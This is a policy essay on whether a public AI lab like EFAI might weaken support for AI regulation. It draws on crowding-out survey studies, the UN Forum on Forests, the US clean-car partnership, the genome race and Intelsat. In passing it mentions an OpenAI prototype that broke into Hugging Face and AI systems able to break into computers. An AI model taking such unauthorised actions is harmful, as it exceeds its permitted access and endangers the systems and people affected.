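After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan urged its citizens to save electricity. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel used the campaign to test whether people who feel they have done enough want the government to do less. He surveyed about 12,000 people and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick, according to *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017). People who got the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

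The checklist saved no electricity itself, but it lowered people's support by reminding them of what they had already done. By analogy, publicity about a public lab could displace regulation before the lab has hired anyone.

A checklist with a single, very easy action had no effect, which fits Werfel's explanation that support falls only when people feel they have made real progress. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were also 15 per cent less likely to support the tax, which fits the explanation less well because they had only expressed an opinion. That effect was largest among people who said they cared most about the environment, so the people a campaign for regulation relies on may be susceptible to it too.

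Researchers in New Zealand found a similar effect among 1,846 owners of small rural properties, in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022). Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, reading this lowered their support for climate policy in farming but was less likely to affect their support for biodiversity policy. As with the retirement nudge, the effect was stronger on support for policies addressing the same problem than for policies addressing a different one.

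But *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that individuals, not industry, would bear the policy's costs. Substitution is therefore a risk only in some settings.

### The UN Forum on Forests

Survey participants decide in a few minutes, and their choices have no consequences. Governments have also created weak institutions in real negotiations. After talks on deforestation repeatedly failed to produce an agreement, governments set up the United Nations Forum on Forests rather than abandon the talks. In *Hostage to Norms*, Dimitrov (2005) called the Forum "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers".

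Dimitrov's explanation is partly that governments feel bound by a norm to deal with environmental problems together. Closing the talks would have openly broken that norm, but a forum without powers let them respect it while giving up little. Such forums give governments legitimacy cover. Dimitrov later called them "empty institutions" and argued that they hide the failure of negotiations and relieve the pressure on governments to adopt real policies.

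The Forum achieved little in its early years, and there is still no global forest treaty. It inherited proposals for sustainable forestry that had taken five years to negotiate. By 2004 most countries had not decided whether to carry them out, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. At the 2005 session, which the EU had expected to be a turning point, governments agreed on four global goals, including more protected forest and an end to the loss of forest cover. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026) recounts that they also agreed in principle to negotiate the terms of a voluntary code later.

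The Forum cannot have caused the failures that led to its creation. It could have prevented a later treaty, because governments that wanted more, as the EU did in its hopes for 2005, put their effort into a body that could not deliver it. But the governments that had blocked a treaty before 2000 could have blocked a later one in any other setting. IISD's *UN Forum Prepares for 2030 Review of International Arrangement on Forests* reports that delegates in 2026 still described forests as a low priority for the countries that fund the Forum. The Forum was therefore mostly a result of the treaty's failure, though it may have made that failure easier to accept. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, q was already low, so p could not be large.

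One participant in the 2026 session suggested that donors saw the Forum as "a talk shop", and a body with that reputation gives governments little cover. A public lab would have buildings, supercomputers and published results, so it is likely to do more good than the Forum and to be more convincing evidence that governments are acting.

### What surveys about AI show

No published experiment appears to have tested whether news of a public AI lab lowers support for rules on private developers. The closest studies measure which kinds of control people prefer.

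*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policy packages whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. A joint lab is both public and international, so it may well win approval in most of these countries. But the experiment did not test whether people who have been promised such a lab stop asking for rules.

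*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust to manage increasingly powerful AI. The six options included the US government, a private company and a multinational partnership. Because people had to pick one, their answers cannot show whether a partnership would reduce their support for government oversight.

A June 2026 poll of American voters comes closer to the question. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the poll offered standards as an alternative, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The fall looks like substitution, but it may only mean that many voters had backed a ban because they wanted some kind of control, and preferred standards when offered them. Only 6 per cent wanted data centres with no AI rules. The result also may not apply to a public lab, which, unlike standards,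 would not by itself restrict anyone.

The same poll suggests that binding rules could lose considerable support and still be more popular than voluntary ones. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. The largest fall in support in the carbon-tax experiments was 19 points. If a lab moved 19 per cent of voters from required to voluntary review, required review would still lead by 46 to 41. In the United States, at least, a lab would probably do more harm by changing what legislators do than by turning voters against regulation.

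### What carries over to a public lab

The finding most relevant to EFAI is that a weak measure lowers support for a strong one only if both address the same problem. EFAI's founders present it as a project for competitiveness and technological independence. To a voter worried about AI catastrophe, EFAI is closer to a retirement nudge offered beside a carbon tax than to a green-energy nudge. A lab that governments presented as their answer to AI risk would be much more likely to displace rules.

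Carbon taxes and AI regulation also differ in who pays. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, which gives them a motive to believe that a painless alternative will work. The immediate costs of licensing or compute limits would fall on a few companies. The results of *Moderating spillover* suggest that a public lab would therefore reduce support for regulation less, unless opponents persuaded voters that the rules would take away jobs or useful products. Ministers who hope to attract AI investment already have a motive to believe that a lab will work, regardless of who pays for regulation.

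But Malhotra and colleagues found that a weak measure lowered support for a strong one even though the laws in their study would have restricted companies. People can also drop a demand because they think someone is dealing with the problem, and a public lab could easily give that impression.

These experiments measured answers to hypothetical questions, usually within a single survey, not whether laws were passed or dropped. They therefore cannot show whether the effect fades in a week or builds up over ten years of ministerial speeches. A new incident like the Hugging Face break-in could also eliminate the effect. The American clean-car programme, which ran alongside frozen fuel-economy standards from 1993 to 2002, is better evidence of how legislators act over such a period.

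A survey experiment could test this directly for AI at low cost. Researchers could show a random half of the sample a news story about a new joint lab, then ask everyone whether developers should need a licence to train the most capable systems. Other groups could read that the lab is for safety, that it is for industrial policy, or that it trails private companies by a wide margin. If 65 per cent of people who haven't seen the story support licensing, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point fall. Detecting a ten-point fall would take fewer than 400 per group.

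### How a lab should report its own lag

The carbon-tax experiments suggest that a lab can prevent much of the displacement by being candid about its limits. People in the last experiment learned that the nudge would do little and that most emissions came from elsewhere. A lab should likewise report how far it trails and what it cannot control. EFAI should publish the roughly thirtyfold gap between its computing time and that of a single cluster Anthropic rents, and state plainly that it has no power to inspect or stop any private developer.

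Hearing only that Europe's lab is 30 times smaller could mislead a minister into concluding that the lab needs more money, or that rules would slow Europe down further. Acting on either conclusion would do nothing about the systems that private companies are building.

Timing also matters. Participants learned about the nudge's small effect just before choosing. A figure in the back of an annual report is unlikely to work as well as one the lab's director gives to a parliamentary committee considering a bill.

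Leaving the correction to outside critics may be less effective. In an experiment with 2,112 people, Kolcava (2023), *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how people respond when critics denounce shallow company measures as greenwashing. The criticism changed people's attitudes but only modestly affected the policies they wanted. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they give a lab some reason to state its limits before anyone accuses it of hiding them.

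Telling participants how weak the nudge was did not reduce their support for it, which should reassure the founders of a public lab. But the participants were not deciding on a budget, and a lab that must ask ministers for money has a reason to overstate its capabilities. An independent evaluator should therefore measure how far the lab trails private companies, and would need information from those companies about their unreleased systems.

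*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Governments could likewise present a public lab as one part of a plan that also includes binding rules. But a minister could call the lab "a first step" without planning a second, so the announcement should name those rules and give a date for the bill.

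## The American clean-car programme and frozen fuel-economy standards, 1993 to 2002

In September 1993 White House staff drafted *Q's and A's on CAFE*, a set of answers to questions they expected about a new research programme for fuel-efficient cars. In it they called the programme "a first step" towards better mileage. Congress did not order higher fuel-economy standards until 2007.

In the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, the US government worked with General Motors, Ford and Chrysler for a little over eight years to develop a family car that would go up to three times as far on a gallon of fuel. The binding fuel-economy standard for ordinary cars did not change during that time. Environmental groups concluded that the carmakers were using the research to escape regulation.

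### The standards and the 1992 pledge

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, two years after the Arab oil embargo. They apply to the average of all the cars a company sells in a model year, so a company can sell an inefficient model if it also sells enough efficient ones. It pays a fine if its average falls short. The American Prospect's *Breakdown Lane* (2001) recounts how the standard for cars rose from 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1978 to 27.5 mpg in 1985 and then levelled off. Light trucks, which include pickups and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), had to average only 20.7 mpg.

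Attempts to raise fuel-economy standards had failed before the partnership existed. In May 1991 the Senate energy committee voted 14–5 against 40 mpg by 2001 and 13–6 against a milder 37 mpg by 2006, as Crow (1991) reported in *Watching Washington CAFE and FTA Issues*. Bill Clinton nevertheless promised 40 mpg by 2000 and 45 mpg by 2015 in his 1992 presidential campaign.

### What each side wanted in 1993

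Clinton announced the partnership on 29 September 1993, after six months of talks with the carmakers. Its best-known aim was to build a production prototype within about ten years, meaning a car that a company could then manufacture economically. The car was to reach about 80 mpg, three times the 26.6 mpg of a typical 1994 family sedan, while being as safe, roomy and affordable as that sedan.

In *Rethinking the Car of the Future* (Issues in Science and Technology), the transport researcher Daniel Sperling described the motives on both sides. The White House wanted better relations with the industry, new work for the national weapons laboratories and a stronger environmental record. The carmakers wanted help with long-term research. According to press reports, they also hoped to avoid higher CAFE standards and California's requirement to sell zero-emission cars.

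In their declaration of intent, the White House's *Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles*, the government and the carmakers looked forward to breakthroughs that "can make regulatory interventions irrelevant". The carmakers promised to put fuel-saving technologies into ordinary cars once the technologies became commercially viable, but they did not commit to spending any particular sum or to selling the new car. When reporters asked about subsidies at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993), an official replied that "Detroit determines what's commercially feasible, not the government."

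The carmakers were far from sure that the goal was possible. A senior Chrysler engineer said his colleagues could not even picture such a car, according to the Roanoke Times' *80-Mile-Per-Gallon Car Planned* (1993). The carmakers had accepted a research target with no penalty for missing it, while facing a president who had promised a binding one.

Clinton's position was ambiguous. In *Remarks Announcing the Clean Car Initiative* (Clinton, 1993), he said the government would "in no way abdicate" its responsibility for near-term improvements, but he hoped for a vehicle that would let it "scrap a lot of the regulation in place today". When reporters at the briefing pressed officials on the 40 mpg pledge, an official replied that the agreement was "not about CAFE" and that near-term changes were still under consideration.

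According to a note to the staff reviewing the draft answers, two White House offices advised against discussing the coming climate plan at the launch, because details would shift attention from the clean car to a debate about "what specific increases should be sought". This is good evidence that officials wanted to keep fuel-economy standards out of the news that day. It does not prove they had given up on them, since the same draft included a line, still in brackets, promising to pursue 40 mpg if it looked reasonable in the time left.

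### How Congress froze the standards

In April 1994, six months after the launch, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began work on new light-truck standards. The agency meant them to cover some or all of the model years from 1998 to 2006, according to the Federal Register (1999). That November, the Republicans won both houses of Congress.

A year later Congress added a clause to the Department of Transportation's annual funding law that barred the department from spending any of the money to prepare, propose or issue a fuel-economy standard that differed from those already issued. The League of Conservation Voters' *1999 Scorecard Vote* (1999) traces the clause to Tom DeLay, a senior House Republican. The standards remained law, but the department could not pay anyone to work on changing them. Congress renewed the ban every year through fiscal year 2001.

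In September 1999 three senators proposed a non-binding resolution against renewing the ban on raising fuel-economy standards, and lost 55–40. They tried again in 2000 and settled for a study by the National Academy of Sciences. In 2003 the regulator made the first increase after the ban, raising the truck standard for model years 2005 to 2007, eventually to 22.2 mpg.

### Cost, prototypes and reviews

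The partnership had no budget of its own. Officials counted existing research at five federal agencies towards it. GAO, Congress's auditor, put the total at $1.25 billion for fiscal years 1995 to 1999 in *Cooperative Research* (2000), but warned that 45 per cent of this was only loosely relevant or outside the partnership's control. The rest comes to about $690 million, or less than $140 million a year. The carmakers reported spending about $980 million a year on related research, or around 5 per cent of their research budgets. Much of this was private work that they did not share.

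In early 2000 all three companies showed concept cars, one-off vehicles built to demonstrate a technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003) reports that all three cars reached 70 mpg or more. The ESX3, from DaimlerChrysler (formerly Chrysler), reached 72 mpg but would have cost about $7,500 more than the company's ordinary family sedan. General Motors' Precept reached 80 mpg, as Clinton (2000) announced in *Statement on the General Motors Announcement on Hybrid Vehicle Fuel Economy*, but its lightweight materials made it too expensive to produce.

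The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the research almost every year. In 1999 its committee found good progress but serious technical and cost obstacles. In the sixth review, the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation* (2000), the committee congratulated the carmakers on a "major milestone" but noted that they had not yet settled on a way to clean the exhaust well enough to meet new pollution rules. The three cars used diesel engines, which are economical but dirty. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Research Program of the Partnership for a New Generation* (2001), the committee commented on the programme's goals for the first time, because the car market and the pollution rules had changed so much.

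These reviewers were judging a research programme, and by that measure it did well. They could praise its progress each year even though the average fuel economy of new vehicles did not improve.

In January 2002 the Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, replaced the partnership with FreedomCAR, a research programme focused on hydrogen fuel cells and involving the same three carmakers. Business Fleet's *U.S. Abandons Deadline for 80 MPG Supercars* quotes a General Motors manager who said it would have been "very, very difficult" to sell an 80 mpg car at a comparable price.

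New vehicles averaged 24 mpg in 2000, about the same as 22 years earlier, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Senate ditches fuel economy measure*. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reports that the average fell in 2001 to its lowest point since 1980. The main reason was the boom in SUVs. If every company exactly met both the car and truck standards, raising trucks from a quarter of sales to half would lower the average from 25.4 mpg to 23.6 without any model becoming less economical. By 2000 light trucks and SUVs accounted for more than half of sales.

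### Did the partnership stop the standards from rising?

Senators used the partnership as an argument against higher standards. In June 1999 Abraham, then a senator for Michigan, promised to fight higher standards by every legislative means. In *An Effort to Raise the CAFE Standards*, Abraham (1999) told colleagues that the partnership's technologies were on the way "thanks to a strategy that places cooperation over punitive government mandates". That September Michigan's other senator, Carl Levin, asked the Senate in *Statement of Senator Levin on CAFE Amendment* (1999) to reject the resolution and "keep on the partnership track".

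But Levin turned to the partnership last, after arguing that the standards forced people into small, dangerous cars and favoured foreign companies over American workers. Both men represented the car industry's home state and would almost certainly have voted the same way without a research programme to cite. The partnership could have mattered more to senators from other states, and eight changed votes would have reversed the result. Even then, the resolution would not have bound anyone, and the House still wanted the ban.

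The House does not seem to have needed the partnership as political cover in 2000. It voted on 19 May to keep the freeze and on 14 June to end the partnership's funding, which a later compromise restored. Members who relied on the partnership as an excuse would hardly have tried to abolish it within a month. The Coalition for Vehicle Choice, which campaigned against higher standards, published an account of that year's debate, *CAFE 'freeze' debate of 2000*, that stresses road safety, consumer choice and the economy and does not mention the partnership.

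Ending the partnership did not lead Congress to raise the standards either. The Senate refused higher standards in March 2002 and again in July 2003, when it passed an industry-backed amendment by 66–30 in place of a 40 mpg standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Toughen Fuel-Mileage Rules Thwarted*. These votes are limited evidence that the partnership had not been the obstacle, because opponents could now cite FreedomCAR instead. But Congress did raise the standards in December 2007, to 35 mpg by 2020, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *History of Fuel Economy* (2011) records. The government was still running a research partnership with the carmakers at the time, so the research did not rule out regulation once Congress wanted it.

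Displacement is more plausible in the two years before the ban. The Department of Transportation already had the authority to raise standards, so Clinton did not need a new law, and his party controlled Congress until January 1995. John Buntin, writing in The American Prospect, says the administration "quietly abandoned" the 40 mpg pledge after creating the partnership, and that the partnership defused environmentalists' demands. Regulation had not stopped altogether, since the regulator was working on truck standards in 1994. But it was still developing the standard for model year 1998 when Congress imposed the ban 19 months later.

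That delay may have prevented a higher truck standard. The ban, whose text GAO reproduces, applied to any standard that differed from those issued before it became law. If the regulator had already issued a higher truck standard, the ban would have kept it in place. Congress could have written a clause that lowered the standard, but its members would then have had to cut it openly instead of leaving it alone.

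The partnership may have caused the delay, but this is uncertain. In the 1993 draft answers, staff said the government would decide on near-term standards after reviewing its options and hoped to do so with the industry's "candid assistance". Officials who had just promised to replace confrontation with cooperation had a reason not to rush out a rule their partners opposed. But the carmakers would have fought any rule even without a partnership, which could have caused the same delay.

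The partnership could have done net harm without being the main cause of the freeze. In the Congressional Record's *Department of Transportation and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (1999), Senator Dianne Feinstein estimated that holding SUVs and light trucks to the car standard would save a million barrels of oil a day. If the partnership's own technologies saved 10,000 barrels a day, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would have done net harm by lowering the chance of the truck rule by more than one percentage point. It is easy to believe that it had an effect of that size in 1993 and 1994, even though Congress would probably have blocked the rule anyway.

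### The hybrids came from companies outside the partnership

In December 1999 Honda began selling the Insight in the United States, a small hybrid car that got about 70 mpg on the highway. Toyota planned to follow in the summer of 2000 with the Prius, which got roughly 60. Both cost about $20,000. The partnership had excluded both companies, and its members had only concept cars to show.

Sperling (2001) argued in *Public-Private Technology R&D Partnerships* that the programme indirectly advanced clean-car technology by inspiring European and Japanese companies to invest more aggressively. If he is right, the programme deserves some credit for the fuel saved by those companies' cars, and counting only American technology understates its benefits.

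But rivals had other reasons to build such cars. American carmakers told GAO that petrol was more expensive in Europe and Japan and that buyers there already wanted smaller vehicles. They also pointed out that the Prius and the Insight did not match the comfort and performance of a family sedan. Buntin drew the opposite conclusion to Sperling, arguing that if Honda and Toyota could sell such cars, Detroit could have met a standard close to the one Clinton promised.

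### How far the case applies to a public AI lab

The biggest difference is that the regulated companies were partners in the public project. GAO found that industry representatives chaired every technical team except the one for fuel cells, and that one of the teams had no government members. According to Sperling, the three carmakers lobbied to save the partnership's funding when it was in danger. Levin could therefore present the companies' own work as a reason not to regulate them.

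A European minister cannot say the same of EFAI, whose known partners include no leading developer. The comparison would be much closer if companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic chose the lab's research and lobbied for its budget.

The partnership and the standards were also both meant to save fuel, just as the green-energy nudge and the carbon tax were meant to cut pollution. EFAI, as its founders present it, does not share a purpose with rules on AI risk.

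It was reasonable to hope that research on clean cars would make regulation unnecessary, because a successful car could have solved much of the problem if enough people had bought it. By contrast, a safe system built by a public AI lab would leave private systems as dangerous as before unless the companies adopted the lab's methods.

Both projects have distant deadlines. The partnership's production prototypes were due in 2004, more than three years after Clinton would leave office even if re-elected, so he would never have to answer for missing the date. EFAI's private partners have committed money for five years, and Macron is due to leave office in May 2027, around the time the lab is supposed to start work.

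The car standards also became less effective without anyone repealing them, because buyers moved to vehicles that faced a weaker rule. The EU already has an AI Act, as the United States already had CAFE. If EFAI weakens regulation, the result may be a law that nobody updates as companies change how they build and use AI, which is harder to notice than a failed bill.

The best defence of the partnership is that it spurred Honda and Toyota to race to beat Detroit, which gave drivers more fuel-efficient cars. The same effect is a risk in AI, because private developers who are frightened by a public lab into moving faster may build more dangerous systems sooner.

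## The public Human Genome Project and its private rival, 1998 to 2003

Unlike the clean-car programme, in which American carmakers were partners, the Human Genome Project had a private competitor. Governments and a British charity paid for the project, which set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters long. In 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would finish first and sell access to its data. The public scientists released their data for free as they worked. By 2003 anyone could get every gene in Celera's version for free, although no law had stopped Celera from selling access to its data. This case is the best evidence that a public project can limit a private company without a binding rule.

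### The race

The project began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005, after a final sequencing phase that would cost about $1 billion, according to *Random Shotgun Fire*. Its scientists first mapped the genome, then broke each mapped region into fragments, read the fragments and reassembled them. This method was slow, but they always knew roughly where a fragment belonged.

Celera's founder, Craig Venter, planned to skip the maps. The company would break up the whole genome at once, read millions of random fragments on new machines that ran around the clock, and use software to work out how they overlapped. He expected to finish within three years and at much lower cost than the public project. Its scientists had considered this method and rejected it because they feared gaps and errors.

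At first, some people called for an end to the public project's federal funding, and in June 1998 a US House committee held a hearing on whether Celera had made the project redundant. Venter had already suggested that the public scientists sequence the mouse instead. Francis Collins, who led the work at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the committee that Celera planned to release data only every three months and could stop whenever its shareholders wished. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) credits the public project's promise to release data daily with helping to save it.

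The public project then sped up. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubled the share of the genome that its Sanger Centre would sequence, from a sixth to a third, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* That October, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, moved the completion date to the end of 2003 and promised a "working draft" by the end of 2001. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* reported that the project's leaders later brought the draft forward to spring 2000. They concentrated the work in five large centres and adopted the same machines as Celera.

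On 26 June 2000, Celera and the public project announced their results together at the White House, which had pressed them to settle their dispute. Neither Celera's first assembly of the genome nor the public project's rough draft was finished, and the geneticist Philip Green called the choice of date "wholly arbitrary" in Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. Both published papers in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public scientists filled gaps and corrected errors until they declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

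### Daily release and Celera's head start

The public project's rule on sharing data was older than Celera. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda, where John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed that large laboratories put every assembled DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters online, preferably every day. American rules had previously allowed laboratories six months to release their data. The two men had shared data this way while sequencing a worm, and Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the rule, known as the Bermuda Principles, to that work. Quick release exposed errors and stopped laboratories from duplicating one another's work. Many participants also wanted to keep raw sequence free of patents. But in 1997 some centres were still releasing data only once a quarter.

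Celera sold access to a database. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, according to Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Customers could not share the data and had to negotiate a licence to use them commercially. The drug companies knew the data would be free within about two years, but Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

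Celera was therefore selling early access to the sequence. Without the public project, it could have charged for the sequence until another competitor produced one. Instead, after the 2001 papers, it had exclusive control of only 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes, or 6 per cent. The public scientists released their own sequences of 1,047 of these in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

### What Celera's control cost other researchers

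Williams tested whether Celera's temporary control of these genes affected later research. She compared them with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. For each gene, she counted the papers on its links to human traits and diseases, the links scientists had found, and the diagnostic tests available.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Shortfall, as a share of the average for all genes | Shortfall after allowing for earlier research |
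|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 40% | 15% |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 36% | 35% |
| Genes with a firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 33% | 21% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 38% | 23% |

The simple comparison exaggerates the effect because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which left Celera with less promising ones. The last column adjusts for this using the number of papers published on each gene between 1970 and 2000.

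Williams also followed individual genes over time and found that research on a Celera gene increased in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. She then compared genes released in 2002 with genes released in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar interest before 2001. Scientists soon published about as many papers a year on the later group as on the earlier one, but knowledge of the later group remained behind. Her results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of Celera's control and not making it up afterward.

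She put the overall loss at 20 to 30 per cent. Some of it may not be a loss to science as a whole, since researchers may have worked on other genes instead. She did not measure the benefit of Celera's entry into the race, which may have given everyone the genome sooner.

The study is good evidence that public release limited a harm, which was that too little research took place. But if research on these genes had been dangerous, Celera's restrictions would have made people safer by slowing it, and the public project would have removed that protection.

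### Patent law and the statement of March 2000

Daily release also made raw sequence harder to patent, but only because patent law requires an invention to be new, and a rival can hardly claim that a sequence already online is new. The NIH could not simply forbid the researchers it funded to seek patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act lets recipients of federal grants keep the rights to their inventions. Instead, it declared raw sequence unsuitable for patenting and monitored its grantees' patent filings.

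The US patent office rejected an early application on gene fragments in 1992. Between 1999 and 2001 it revised its guidelines on how applicants must describe a genetic invention and show its use. Most of Celera's applications on genes in its database eventually failed. Maxson Jones and colleagues count the Bermuda meetings among the events that led to the new guidelines, so the public project may have helped bring about a binding rule instead of displacing one. This partly supports the argument that public expertise improves regulation, although these rules concerned ownership, not safety.

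On 14 March 2000 Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for raw data on the genome to be "made freely available to scientists everywhere". The White House's *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) contains that call and also supports intellectual property protection for gene-based inventions. Talks between Celera and the public project had broken down earlier that month, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Clinton and Blair make human genome plea*, but Clinton's science adviser denied any connection.

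The statement was not binding, and Celera said it agreed with it. Celera's shares still fell by nearly 20 per cent, as Bioprocess Online (2000) reported, and other biotechnology shares fell too. Investors had mistaken the statement for an attack on all gene patents, and the White House press secretary made the misunderstanding worse. The apparent prospect of a new rule alarmed them, not daily release, which they had known about for years.

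### Celera's use of the public data

Celera could download everything its competitors released. In *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), it combined its own data, enough to cover the genome 5.1 times, with enough public data to cover it another 2.9 times.

The two sides bitterly disputed how much Celera gained from the public data. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued that Celera had not produced an independent sequence. It had cut the public sequence into fragments that each overlapped the next by half, so software could easily put them back together. When they tested this method on one finished chromosome, half of the result lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With randomly placed fragments, the figure was only 11,000, even with two and a half times as much data.

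Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that a single finished chromosome was too easy a test. When they repeated the test with all the public data, most of which were still rough, the figure fell to 6,800. They said the order of the pieces came from Celera's own 27 million fragments. Celera's side described an assembly based on those fragments in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004). Venter told Holding, in *Celera defends human sequence* (2004), that he hoped it would end "all this whining" about the public data.

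Celera could probably have assembled much of the genome without the public sequence. But both sides agree that its published version used public data, which were free and filled gaps. The public scientists could not use Celera's data in the same way because Celera's terms barred them from redistributing it.

### Would open release restrain an AI company?

A public AI lab devoted to open science, as EFAI is meant to be, would give private developers the same advantage. A company could read everything the lab published, add its own secret methods and far more computing power, and tell the lab nothing. If the lab discovered a cheaper way to train powerful models, the companies with the most processors would gain the most, and open release could then lead to a dangerous system sooner.

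The genome was also a fixed target. Celera stopped in 2001, so the public scientists needed only two more years to release everything it had. AI companies keep improving their models. A lab two years behind them could give away in 2029 what they had in 2027, but by then they would have something better to sell. The public scientists also had the money to keep up with Celera, whereas EFAI's budget is far too small to keep up with AI companies.

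Celera's customers paid millions for a lead of two years or less, so a company can do good business even when a free version is on the way. Free public models could still reduce AI companies' profits, leaving them less money for the next system, and this is the best reason to think that open public output would restrain private developers. But free competition for older models would also give companies more reason to hurry to the next one, which they could still charge for.

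Even a public lab that kept up would not remove the danger. Celera could do harm by restricting access to the genome sequence, and a free copy solved that problem. An AI system that can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whoever owns it. Publishing an equivalent of the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face would not have made that prototype safer, and it would have given criminals a similar system.

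Competition also led the public scientists to lower their standards for a time. They had aimed for a near-perfect sequence, but after Celera's launch they produced a rough draft first. They could correct its errors over the next two years with little harm to anyone. A public AI lab that shortened its safety tests to keep up might not be able to correct its mistakes later.

### What a trailing lab can do without a binding rule

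A trailing lab can keep safety knowledge free for anyone to use. If it publishes a good test for deceptive behaviour before any company does, no company can patent that test and charge rivals to use it. Williams's results suggest this is worth doing, since even a year or two of restricted access held back research. But companies could ignore the test, or release a system that fails it.

The lab can also impose conditions on those who want its help. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust required grant recipients to release their data rapidly. When Germany planned to give a group of drug companies three months' early access to its data, American officials warned that this would exclude German scientists from the project. By the 1998 Bermuda meeting, Germany had lifted the policy for its sequencing laboratories.

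EFAI could use the same kind of leverage on the start-ups it hopes to create. In return for computing time, it could require them to let outsiders test their most capable systems, under a contract that stays in force after the start-ups leave. It could not impose such terms on OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not need its computers, just as the leaders of the genome project could not impose daily data release on Celera.

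## Intelsat: an international operator with legal limits on its rivals

The leaders of the genome project could only compete with Celera. Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites, also had a treaty that restricted its rivals. From 1973 to 1997, member governments had to consult Intelsat before they, or any company under their jurisdiction, used another system for international traffic. The rule was meant to protect Intelsat from "significant economic harm". Intelsat therefore had something close to a pairing of a public project with legal limits on its rivals, which the clean-car programme and the genome project lacked.

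### Founding, ownership and votes

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the government that it planned its own satellite system. Officials expected AT&T's system to serve mainly rich countries. They wanted one that would also reach poorer countries, to win them over before the Soviet Union did, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI.

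Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in 1962. It was a private company, but the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States and 13 other countries founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

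Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. The most important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States could block any decision but could not pass the most important ones alone. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later.

The resulting treaty opened for signature in 1971. Each country named an operator to invest in Intelsat, usually its state telephone monopoly, and the operator's share of ownership matched its share of use. Every user paid the same rate for the same type of service. Votes on the board were still proportional to use, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent of them. In the Assembly of Parties, where the governments met, each country had one vote and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The Assembly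 would judge whether rival systems would harm Intelsat, so the United States could now be outvoted on its own companies' satellites.

### The economic harm test

According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz 1986), American negotiators originally asked members to promise not to set up or use any other system for international public services. France led a group that wanted to allow regional systems, partly because Intelsat was awarding too few contracts outside the United States.

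Their compromise was Article XIV(d) of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*. It required a member planning a separate international system to provide all relevant information and consult the Assembly first. The Assembly then had six months to report whether the system would interfere with Intelsat's signals, cause it significant economic harm or obstruct direct links between its members. Domestic systems needed only a technical check, and the treaty exempted satellites used solely for national security.

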